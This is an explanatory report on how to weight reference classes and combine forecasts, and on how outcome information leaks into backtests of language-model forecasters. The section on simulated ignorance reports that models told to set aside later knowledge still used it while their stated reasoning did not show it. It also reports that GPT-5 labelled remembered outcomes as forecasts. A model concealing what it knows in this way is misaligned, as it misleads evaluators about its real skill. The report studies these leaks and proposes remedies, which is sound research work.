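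The hardest objection to answer is that seed questions may not resemble target questions. An expert who knows last year's accident figures well may be no better than colleagues at forecasting accidents with a new technology. Splitting the seed questions can't reveal this mismatch, because no target question is scored.

### Weights from rules instead of records

Another approach is to choose weights from what is visible before the outcome. In *Rule-Based Forecasting*, Collopy and Armstrong (1992) wrote 99 rules for combining four simple methods of extending a time series. One method repeated the last value, one fitted a straight line to the whole record, and two gave more weight to recent trends. The rules drew on published research and on recordings of five experts thinking aloud as they made forecasts.

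The rules used 18 features of each series, such as whether the trend was statistically significant, whether the latest value was unusual, and whether known forces were pushing the series up or down. One rule gave more weight to a forecast that repeated the last value if a recent pattern looked suspicious. Other rules weakened the trend at longer horizons. With a damping factor of 5%, the forecast used 95% of the estimated trend for the second year and 90.25% for the third.

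Collopy and Armstrong developed the rules on 36 annual economic and demographic series and tested them on 90 others, in groups of 18, 36 and 36. After each of the first two tests, they added the tested series to the development set and revised the rules. The rules' median percentage error was 13% lower than that of equal weights at one year and 42% lower at six. In the last group, the rules beat equal weights on 61% of the series at both horizons, but they did worse on the mean percentage error, which is more sensitive to a few large misses.

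These figures overstate the benefit of the weights alone. The equal-weight forecast came from an earlier forecasting competition, combined different methods, and lacked the rules' adjustments for unusual values and their damping of trends. It was also a weak baseline at six years, with larger errors than the typical method it combined. A direct test would have averaged the four methods in the rule base equally, with the same adjustments.

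The rules helped most when a series had a significant trend, low uncertainty and few signs of instability. They also helped when the forecasters knew which forces were acting on the series. In those cases, the typical error was 23% lower than with equal weights. Without that knowledge, the two methods did about equally well. For series with two or more signs of instability, the rules did slightly worse. This analysis used all 126 series, including those from which Collopy and Armstrong had developed the rules, so it is weaker evidence than the main test.

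For reference classes, a similar rule might give a country's own history more weight when its government and borders have been stable, and less after a coup. The forecaster wouldn't need a track record for that country's class. But someone would still have to test the rule on many countries, and Collopy and Armstrong had trouble testing their rules even with 126 series. One potentially important rule, for series whose last value was unusual, applied to only two.

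### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

For yes-or-no questions, the forecaster also has to choose whether to average probabilities or log-odds. In an example from the forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds*, one expert gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. The post favors averaging probabilities when the forecaster doesn't know which expert to trust. The two averages are usually much closer when all the forecasts are between 10% and 90%.

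The newest large comparison uses language models. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, took forecasts from ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks models about unresolved questions and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions, then combined models in pairs, leaving out the best model in each group. That gave 1,121 pairs:

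| Rule for combining a pair | At least as good as both members | Within 5% of the group's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights on probabilities | 95.7% | 65.1% |
| Learned weights on log-odds | 91.2% | 41.7% |
| Plain average of probabilities | 65.7% | 30.8% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 61.5% | 33.5% |

The plain averages did about equally well, and learning the weights made a much larger difference than switching to log-odds. This fits the two-source calculation, because each pair had about 500 or more questions to learn its weights from, far more than the 25 in the example.

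But Peng and colleagues let the learned weights add up to more or less than 1. Two models whose forecasts are usually too high can get a weight of 0.4 each, which lowers every forecast as well as combining the two. They report that recalibrating single models can't generally explain the gains, but a plain average with the same freedom to rescale would be a fairer comparison. They also divided the questions at random, so they could fit weights to later questions and then test them on earlier ones. Closely related questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain in only one, could be split between the fitting and test sets.

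Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models about questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. He set the weights on 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 later ones. The plain average of the models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, better than the median's 0.343, and averaging log-odds did worse than both. A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model, scored 0.241.

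Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the plain average and only slightly worse than the learned weights. Much of the learned weights' large advantage over the plain average probably came from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its gain came from a minority on which the average was badly wrong. Douven also found that a simple formula using two of the models scored 0.243. That formula can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%.

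The learned weights contained some information, since they ranked true statements above false ones more often than the plain average did. Douven found that they correlated more with the independence of a model's errors (0.48) than with its accuracy (−0.08). With only 15 models, the first correlation could be due to chance. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, which no forecaster would choose by judging similarity.

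Equal weights can also do badly when skill varies widely. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a tournament on the success of new ventures in which every combination of language models and people did worse than the best language model alone. Even combining that model with the best human produced less accurate forecasts than the model made alone. However, the forecasters could identify the best model only after the outcomes were known.

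### Pushing the average away from 50%

Human forecasts on the platform Metaculus show a different pattern from Douven's language models. These are the Brier scores for 899 resolved yes-or-no questions, with every forecaster weighted equally:

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Average of log-odds | 0.130 |
| Average of log-odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 |
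| Average of log-odds, pushed away from 36% | 0.120 |

Averaging log-odds usually gives a more extreme forecast than averaging probabilities. That helps when a crowd is too cautious and hurts when its members are overconfident, which may explain why averaging log-odds did well here and badly for Douven. Giving more weight to recent forecasts had a larger effect, reducing the score for averaged probabilities from 0.138 to 0.122. Those weights depend only on each forecast's date, so the forecasters don't need a track record.

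The last two rows use extremizing, with the formula

log-odds of the forecast = b + d × (average log-odds − b)

Here *b* is the log-odds of a starting probability, and a value of *d* above 1 pushes the forecast away from that probability. In both rows, *d* depends on the number of forecasters and approaches 1.73 for a large crowd. This value comes from theory, not from a fit to these questions. The starting probability of 36% is the share of these questions that resolved "yes", so a forecaster at the time would have had to estimate it from earlier questions.

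The starting probability can reverse the direction of the push. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) gives the example of rain in Phoenix, where everyone might agree on a daily base rate of 10%. Suppose two forecasters with different evidence both say 20%. With *d* at 1.5, pushing the forecast away from 50% lowers it to 11%, although both thought rain was more likely than usual. Pushing it away from 10% raises it to 27%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) states more generally that moving an average towards 0 or 1 is justified only if the event's base rate is 50%.

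In the model used in *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), moving the combined forecast slightly closer to 0 or 1 is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters have different amounts of information, but this doesn't justify a large adjustment.

With reference classes, the widest class can supply the starting probability. Suppose an event occurs in 5% of all countries, 10% of those in one class and 15% of those in another, and the target country belongs to both classes. Averaging log-odds gives 12%. But if the features that define the two classes are independent, both among countries where the event occurs and among those where it doesn't, the correct probability is 27%, which the formula gives when *d* is 2. If both classes reflect the same underlying feature, *d* should be 1 and the forecast should stay at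 12%. Backtesting could help find the best value of *d* between 1 and 2. The rule used for the Metaculus forecasts can't be used to find this value because it sets *d* from the number of forecasters, without accounting for how much their evidence overlaps.

### Where the analogy with experts fails

An expert can answer ten seed questions in an afternoon, and a language model can answer a thousand, before answering the target question. A reference class is often used for only one question, so it has no track record.

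The number of cases in a class provides some information that experts can't offer, because it indicates how noisy the class's base rate is. It doesn't indicate how far the class differs from the target. In the report's first worked example, the base rates of 10%, 30% and 60% came from 50, 20 and 10 cases, so their standard errors are about 4, 10 and 15 percentage points. Weighting each class by the inverse of its sampling variance would give the first class 80% of the weight, even though it is the least similar to the target.

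To measure that difference, a tester has to score the rule used to choose the class. Rules such as "countries in the same region" and "countries with the same kind of government" can each supply a base rate for hundreds of past questions, which gives each rule a track record like an expert's. The 25 questions needed to break even in the two-source example would then be feasible to collect for yearly forecasts of conflict, but much harder to collect for the cost overruns of railway tunnels.

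Long horizons slow this down further. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out that a forecaster can't use an error to set weights until the outcome is known.

A recipe's record may also be a weaker guide to new questions than an expert's. An expert brings much the same knowledge and habits to each question in a field, whereas a recipe produces a new set of cases every time. "Same region" might work well for wars that spread across borders and badly for coups with purely domestic causes. A single weight for the recipe would average over both kinds of question. Separate weights would fit each kind better but would each rest on fewer past questions, so estimation error could again make them perform worse than equal weights.

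## How the answer leaks into a backtest

To build a track record for a recipe such as "countries in the same region", a tester has to backtest it on hundreds of old questions and work out what a forecaster could have known when each one opened. Many researchers have a language model search for this information, with the search engine's date filter set to the day the question opened. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* that these filters let through a great deal of information from after the date set.

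They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and had a model write 10 to 20 searches for each. The searches returned about 100 pages per question on Google and slightly fewer on DuckDuckGo. A language model then scored each page from 0, for no useful later information, to 4, for a page that reveals the answer:

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with usable results | 393 | 389 |
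| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page of major later information (3 or 4) | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer (4) | 41% | 55% |

The scoring model matched human labels exactly on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were between neighboring scores. Leaks were more common for older questions. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025, probably because the older pages had had more time to change. A tester who adds older questions to get a larger sample will therefore also add more leaks.

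El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the forecasting model's training had ended. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without pages and 0.242 with clean pages. It fell to 0.108 with only the pages scored 3 or 4. The first two scores are barely better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, so nearly all of the model's apparent skill came from the leaks.

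That is close to a worst case, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw only those pages. If leaks helped by the same amount on 41% of questions and not at all on the rest, the average score would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19. Even that drop of about 0.05 would be much larger than most differences between weighting schemes. In the first worked example, similarity weights had an expected advantage of only 0.006 over equal weights.

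### Four routes past a date filter

The answer leaks most obviously through pages that are updated over time. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. A forecaster looking for a base rate would naturally use such a database, and would then count launches from the period the question covered.

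A page can also leak the answer even if its main text is old. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article with a box of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.

Missing information can be just as revealing. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of relations between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

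The last way the answer can leak is through a page with a wrong date. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Checking the printed dates would not have caught the error.

Numerical records change too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer show the original figures. A tester who sorts companies by profit in 2000 could therefore put Enron in a different reference class from the one a forecaster would have chosen that year.

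### Rankings, questions and training data

Even a search that returns only genuinely old pages can reveal what happened later, because today's search engine ranks them. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. They also searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although that date became associated with politics only in 2021.

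The choice of questions can also leak their answers. Suppose a tester collects questions that had resolved by January 2024, and one of them is "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not have been confirmed until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that a forecaster who knew when the questions in another had resolved could trivially answer at least 10% of them.

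Selecting questions that have already resolved affects a weighting scheme's score, even though the scheme doesn't deduce answers from the selection. Early resolutions add "yes" answers without the matching "no" answers, so they favor whichever scheme gives higher probabilities. Paleka and colleagues recommend including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

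Writing questions afterwards from news reports causes a different problem. Reporters mostly write about things that happened, so a question's wording can give away its answer. One dataset asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Even weak classifiers used such clues to answer more than 80% of yes-or-no questions from this dataset correctly.

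The answer can also leak through a language model, because its training data may describe the outcome. The date a developer gives for the end of the training data is only a rough guide, though testers often rely on it. OpenAI gives October 2023 for one version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had already discussed a possible November meeting. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or using only questions that resolved after the model's release.

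### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

If a model could set aside everything it learned after a given date, decades of old questions would become usable. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. The older questions had resolved before any model's training ended, and the newer ones resolved after every model's training had ended. Without special instructions, the models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap.

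The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, where wars and elections get heavy news coverage. Inspecting the models' written reasoning didn't help, because 98–99% of the explanations contained no explicit reference to later events. Models trained specifically to reason made slightly fewer such references than the others but had larger remaining gaps.

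Li and colleagues checked that the newer questions weren't harder. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones. But those people forecast each question when it was current. For a model that successfully simulated knowing only what was known in January 2023, a question about 2023 would still be easier than one about 2025, so some of the remaining gap may come from the longer forecasting horizon rather than from leaked answers.

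Zhang and Stadie (2026) raise a broader objection to comparisons of this kind in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's training had ended, so none could have learned the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. A model can legitimately know more about the period just after its training ends than about later periods, so its accuracy can drop over time without any leakage. Zhang and Stadie also prove that a steady score doesn't rule leakage out.

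Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of unequal horizons in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*. They asked models about American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions, always telling them that it was the last day of the month before the one in question. Most questions offered four possible values, and guessing would have been right about 27% of the time. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time within the period its knowledge covered and 39% of the time after it, although every forecast was supposed to be a month ahead or less.

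The imaginary date mostly changed how GPT-5 labeled its answers. The share of outcomes it labeled as already known fell from 39% without the date to 1% with it, while accuracy only went from 76% to 75%. In one case, the model predicted that Intel's shares would close January 2021 at $55.51, which was the actual price. Discarding the answers that a model labels as known doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5 still got 75% right on facts from before its knowledge cutoff that it had labeled as unknown. The three other large models showed a weaker contrast in the same direction.

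Even a faint memory can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie describe a leak as a pull towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². Suppose the forecast without the leak is 40% and the event happens, for a score of 0.36. Moving halfway to the outcome raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement.

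One study measured the effect of leaked answers by training two copies of a model on the same documents about 988 questions, but removing the outcomes for one copy. Seeing 64 documents that stated the outcome improved the other copy's score by 0.063 on average. The gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Weighting schemes' scores are also likely to differ most when outcomes are surprising, so a leak can do the most damage on the questions that are most useful for comparing schemes.

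### Leaks through the reference classes

A person or a language model may remember what happened next, and that memory can influence how they choose the cases, draw the boundaries of the classes or rate similarity. Averaging three base rates doesn't involve any such memory. The timing rule for company growth excludes later outcomes, unlike cross-validation that ignores dates, but it would not prevent this leak. A tester can pick a class because of what happened after the cutoff, even if every case in it is from before the cutoff.

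In an invented example, a tester compares equal weights with pooling on 20 hospital projects, five of which finished more than a year late. One reference class contains 100 other public buildings, 20 of them that late, and the other contains ten earlier hospitals, three of them that late. The tester could reasonably count two earlier hospital extensions, both late, as hospitals or not. The tester also wonders whether to leave out one of the five late test projects because of a strike.

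| Choice | Equal weights | Brier score | Pooling | Brier score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the extensions, keep all 20 test projects | 25.0% | 0.1875 | 20.9% | 0.1892 | Equal weights |
| Add the two extensions | 30.8% | 0.1909 | 22.3% | 0.1882 | Pooling |
| Leave out the extensions and the strike-hit test project | 25.0% | 0.1678 | 20.9% | 0.1662 | Pooling |

Adding the extensions raises the hospitals' base rate from 30% to 42%. Equal weighting gives that class half the weight, so its forecast overshoots the 25% of test projects that were late, while the pooled forecast moves closer to 25%. Dropping the strike-hit project leaves both forecasts unchanged, but it lowers the share of late projects to 21% and so changes which forecast is closer. Each decision is defensible, and none puts a later outcome into a reference class. But a tester who knows the outcomes can see which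 scheme each decision favors, or may find one decision more natural without noticing why.

Hindsight can shape whole classes in the same way. Someone designing classes for a conflict backtest today knows about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and might group together countries with a large foreign army on their border. The data for that class existed in 2021, but few forecasters then had the tester's reason to choose it. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found a similar problem in a list of phrases for analyzing statements by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. They did not count the list as free of later knowledge because its compilers knew the language the bank would later use.

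Similarity ratings are even more exposed, because the outcome can influence each rating separately. Suppose three of the ten past projects in a class were late, and so were 30% of the target projects. If a rater finds all ten equally similar to every target, the forecast is always 30% and the average Brier score is 0.210. If the rater instead knows how each target turned out and rates past projects with the same outcome 20% higher, the forecast becomes 3.6/10.6 = 34% for targets that were late and 3/11.4 = 26% for the rest, and the average score improves to 0.179.

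That is a skill of about 0.15 from ratings that contain no legitimate information, and the improvement is more than ten times the largest gap between schemes in the hospital table. Equal weights and pooling don't use ratings, so this kind of leak favors similarity weights over both.

### Can people set the outcome aside?

The obvious defense is to ask raters to ignore what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments on whether people can do this. Students read roughly 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave the probability of each of four outcomes. Some groups first read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of every four of these groups, that sentence was false.

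Telling people that an outcome had happened raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. For example, students who were told that Britain had won gave a British victory a 57% chance, while a group that read nothing about the result gave it 34%. Most of the reported outcomes were false, so the students can't have been recalling the history.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. The average increase was still 9.2 points. In the third, students tried to guess the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

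Students rated the importance of each fact in the description on a seven-point scale, and this is the result most relevant to similarity ratings. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" averaged 5.8 among students who believed Britain had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had. This was one of the larger differences, and each group had only about 18 students. Still, a rater who thinks a feature was decisive will probably look for past cases that share it.

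Later evidence is more mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, with 890 people, repeated the second experiment and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12 standard deviations. The two failures may not be independent, because both added questions about depressive symptoms and report their results in similar words.

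People can sometimes correct for knowing the outcome. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew the outcome first gave it an average probability of 59%. When the researchers then asked them to estimate it as if they didn't know, they lowered it to 49%, a drop as large as the usual bias. Giving both estimates may have made the difference easier to see. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a review, concludes that warning people has no discernible effect but that helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. Because the size of the bias varies so much between studies, a tester can't subtract a standard correction from every rating.

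### Remedies and their limits

Saving web pages before the cutoff date keeps later edits, new sidebars and false update dates from affecting the backtest. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays resolved Polymarket questions against a fixed copy of public Reddit posts and lets the model read only posts from before a chosen date. For economic data, Arunkumar and colleagues use a collection that preserves each series as it stood on a given date, before later revisions. An archive like this would also have kept Enron's earnings as first reported.

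An archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so Ye and colleagues move on to newer questions as newer models appear. A modern search engine can also leak information by ranking pages in an old collection higher if they later became important. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or older search models, though these give worse results. No one knows how closely backtests on archived pages match live performance. El Lahib and colleagues recommend archives but did not test them, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* says that the match still needs direct validation.

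Filtering out leaky pages after an ordinary search is easier but less reliable. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a second model checked the search results for leaks and flagged at least one for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. Removing pages can also bias the test. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article might have supported the wrong answer before someone updated it. Deleting the updated version means the forecaster doesn't see a misleading page that would have been available at the time.

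*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) filters the model's reasoning instead. It splits the reasoning into separate claims, checks when each became known, and has the model try again if any became known too late. This catches leaks that appear in the reasoning, but a remembered outcome can also raise a probability without being mentioned, as in the clean explanations that Li and colleagues found.

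Training a model only on older text deals with memory more directly. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with a separate version for each year, which lets researchers compare versions trained before and after an outcome. But these models are small. When Qian and colleagues tested three such families on their economic questions, accuracy was close to guessing, at 25–30%, on questions from both before and after the training data ended. A model that has learned so little about the past would probably be bad at identifying which past cases resemble a new one. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) recommends using these models as a conservative benchmark for measuring leakage rather than as the best available forecasters.

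Old text can also contain newer material. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800–1875 that produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". A larger model from the same line of work also produced information from after its period.

These models can still show how well a forecaster can do without any memory of the outcome. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether American economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 0.5, but a model that couldn't have known most of the answers reached 0.64, apparently from general associations with dates and eras. Six of seven modern models beat a reference model that had no access to later text, which is better evidence of memory than beating 0.5.

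The leak's effect on forecast accuracy is harder to detect. Arunkumar and colleagues made 150 monthly forecasts covering 50 quarters, and their test could reliably detect a change in the typical error only if it was at least 9–13%. The estimated effects for economic growth were a few percent. So if removing a leak makes no statistically significant difference, a tester still can't assume the leak is harmless, especially when the weighting schemes being compared also differ by only a few percent.

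The best way to protect similarity ratings is to use raters who don't know how the target turned out. One team can rate the cases while another looks up the outcomes. Hiding the outcomes of the past cases as well would stop a rater from favoring successes or failures. Hiding outcomes works well for obscure building projects but badly for famous wars, and disguising the cases, as in the conflict experiments, helps only partly. The case descriptions can also leak the answer. A writer who knows the outcome is likely to pick the facts that seem relevant in hindsight, and those facts will influence even a rater who knows nothing about the case.

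Researchers can address the choices in the hospital example by fixing a written plan before anyone calculates a score. The plan should list the test questions, specify whether extensions count as hospitals, and set the rule for excluding a project. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 language models, published its plans with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later change. Plans are also useful when researchers depart from them openly. Zhang and Stadie reported an apparent leak of 0.078 in GPT-5.5 under their original analysis and 0.108 after they changed the range of forecast horizons, which they recorded as a departure from the plan. Readers can compare the two numbers to judge how much the change matters.

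But someone who writes a plan in 2026 for a backtest on conflicts between 2015 and 2025 already knows which wars broke out, and can build that knowledge into the classes before fixing them. Reporting the result under every reasonable class boundary offers some protection. In the hospital example, which scheme wins depends on how two extensions are treated, so an honest tester would report that the data favor neither.

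The outcome is unknown to everyone only when a question is live, meaning it has not yet resolved. Paleka and colleagues call testing on live questions the gold standard. The outcome can't influence similarity ratings made for these questions, even when the rater is a language model or an expert who knows the field's history well. Live forecasts also stay useful after their questions resolve. For example, Zhang and Stadie found the possible leak in GPT-5.5 by comparing its answers to old questions with archived forecasts that earlier models had made in real time.

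Live testing doesn't remove luck. Many questions can depend on one event, such as an election, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a forecaster who bets everything on one result may rank first without being the best. They recommend testing over several separate periods. Anyone testing weighting schemes this way has to wait for each period to end before learning from it. A yearly question about every country produces fewer than 200 outcomes each year, most of them an easy "no".

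## AI questions: why so few can test a weighting scheme

There are far fewer AI outcomes each year than conflict outcomes, and the AI event that forecasters most want to date, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no past cases. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to date it using reference classes. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

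Davidson's simplest version treats each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI and didn't. The main input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. If it is 1/N and *n* years have failed, his preferred settings give the next *m* years a chance of

m / (N + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2020, 64 years of research had passed without AGI, and 16 remained until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by then is 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little or no track record, is the special case where the first-trial probability is 1/2. It gives 20%, but it also implies that AGI had a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten years of research, so Davidson looked for a lower first-trial probability in the record of other projects.

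### Four classes and three sets of weights

He used four reference classes. The third column below applies the formula to each of his figures:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 (lower limit), 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | 0.5%, 4.2% or 12% | Most informative |
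| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 or below 1/300 | Below 8.9% or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

Davidson considers the class with the best data the least like AGI. For the first class he listed 11 achievements that took a median of 75 years to complete, but all of them were successes, so he had to guess how much to correct for failures. Two of the four classes supply only upper limits. He combined all four without a formula and settled on 1/300, within a range of 1/1000 to 1/100.

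A weighting formula would have made little difference. Suppose we treat the two upper limits as estimates, using 1/100 for the technologies of 2020, and take the conservative figure for the first class. Equal weights then give 6.8%, and invented weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order of Davidson's ratings, give 6.4%. Even if 6.4% were exactly right, it would take about 60,000 independent questions like this one for its advantage over 6.8% to reach twice the standard error. The choice of figure for the first class matters far more, since the figures for that class range from 0.5% to 12%.

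Davidson did attach numerical weights at a later step, to different ways of counting trials. Besides calendar years, a trial can be a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop one system. Both have grown quickly, so they pack more trials into the years to 2036. He also reserved some weight for AGI being impossible:

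| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The weights explain only part of this range, because the high estimate also puts 80% on counting trials only from 2000, which mostly removes the evidence from earlier failures. But the weights still matter a good deal, since the central estimates for the three ways of counting are 4%, 8% and 15%. Davidson set the weights by intuition. He calculated that the central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

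These are starting weights, which Davidson then adjusts for the lack of AGI so far. If first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 begin with equal weights, 64 years without AGI change the weights to 7%, 36% and 56%. This is a kind of performance weighting, but each year without AGI can only shift weight toward the version that gave AGI the lowest chance.

In the discussion of the forum post *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a critic calls the idea of a first trial "useless". Someone else replies that Davidson's assumption of a constant chance per trial has little effect, because the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes behind it. If so, the reference classes need testing most.

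There will be only one outcome to score in 2036. If AGI has arrived, the high estimate will have the best Brier score (0.67, against 0.85 for the central estimate and 0.98 for the low one), and if it hasn't, the low estimate will. Neither result would show whether computing power should have had 30% of the weight or 40%. Davidson lists a backtest as future work. He would collect the developments that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, then check whether the method gave calibrated forecasts for them.

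### The AI questions that have resolved

Questions with nearer dates have begun to resolve. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had known outcomes. Many of the 38 concerned energy or weapons. On four measures of AI progress, the forecasters gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

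| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules give all the weight to a quantity's own history. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited both rules.

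An early count by Metaculus of its own AI questions was larger, with 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. Metaculus also compared two ways of weighting forecasters on these questions. On the yes-or-no questions, a forecast that used performance weights and extremizing had a better Brier score (0.182) than the time-weighted median (0.207). On the numerical questions the median did better, with a continuous ranked probability score of 0.096 against 0.103 for the performance-weighted forecast. Metaculus calculated that, on 64 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster giving the median's probabilities would score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

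Adding forecasters to a survey does not add questions for testing a weighting scheme. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes forecasts from 421 people on 11 questions, one of which never resolved because OpenAI dropped the risk category it covered. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion.

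Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year early. Those two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow. He counts the other three as within his intervals, although some of them cover dates that haven't arrived yet.

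By contrast, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a six-year-old survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their overall view of the pace of progress "just right". So a verdict on AI forecasters depends on the period and the milestones. The annual State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) will add nine more outcomes next year, including whether Visa or Mastercard makes a rule about who pays when an AI agent's purchase goes wrong.

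These sets overlap, since several include questions about the same benchmarks and the same companies' revenue. Their scores are also published without the base rates and weights behind each forecast. In the survey, 33 people explained their revenue forecasts, but 22 of the explanations were vague, for example saying they would extrapolate earlier trends but not which ones.
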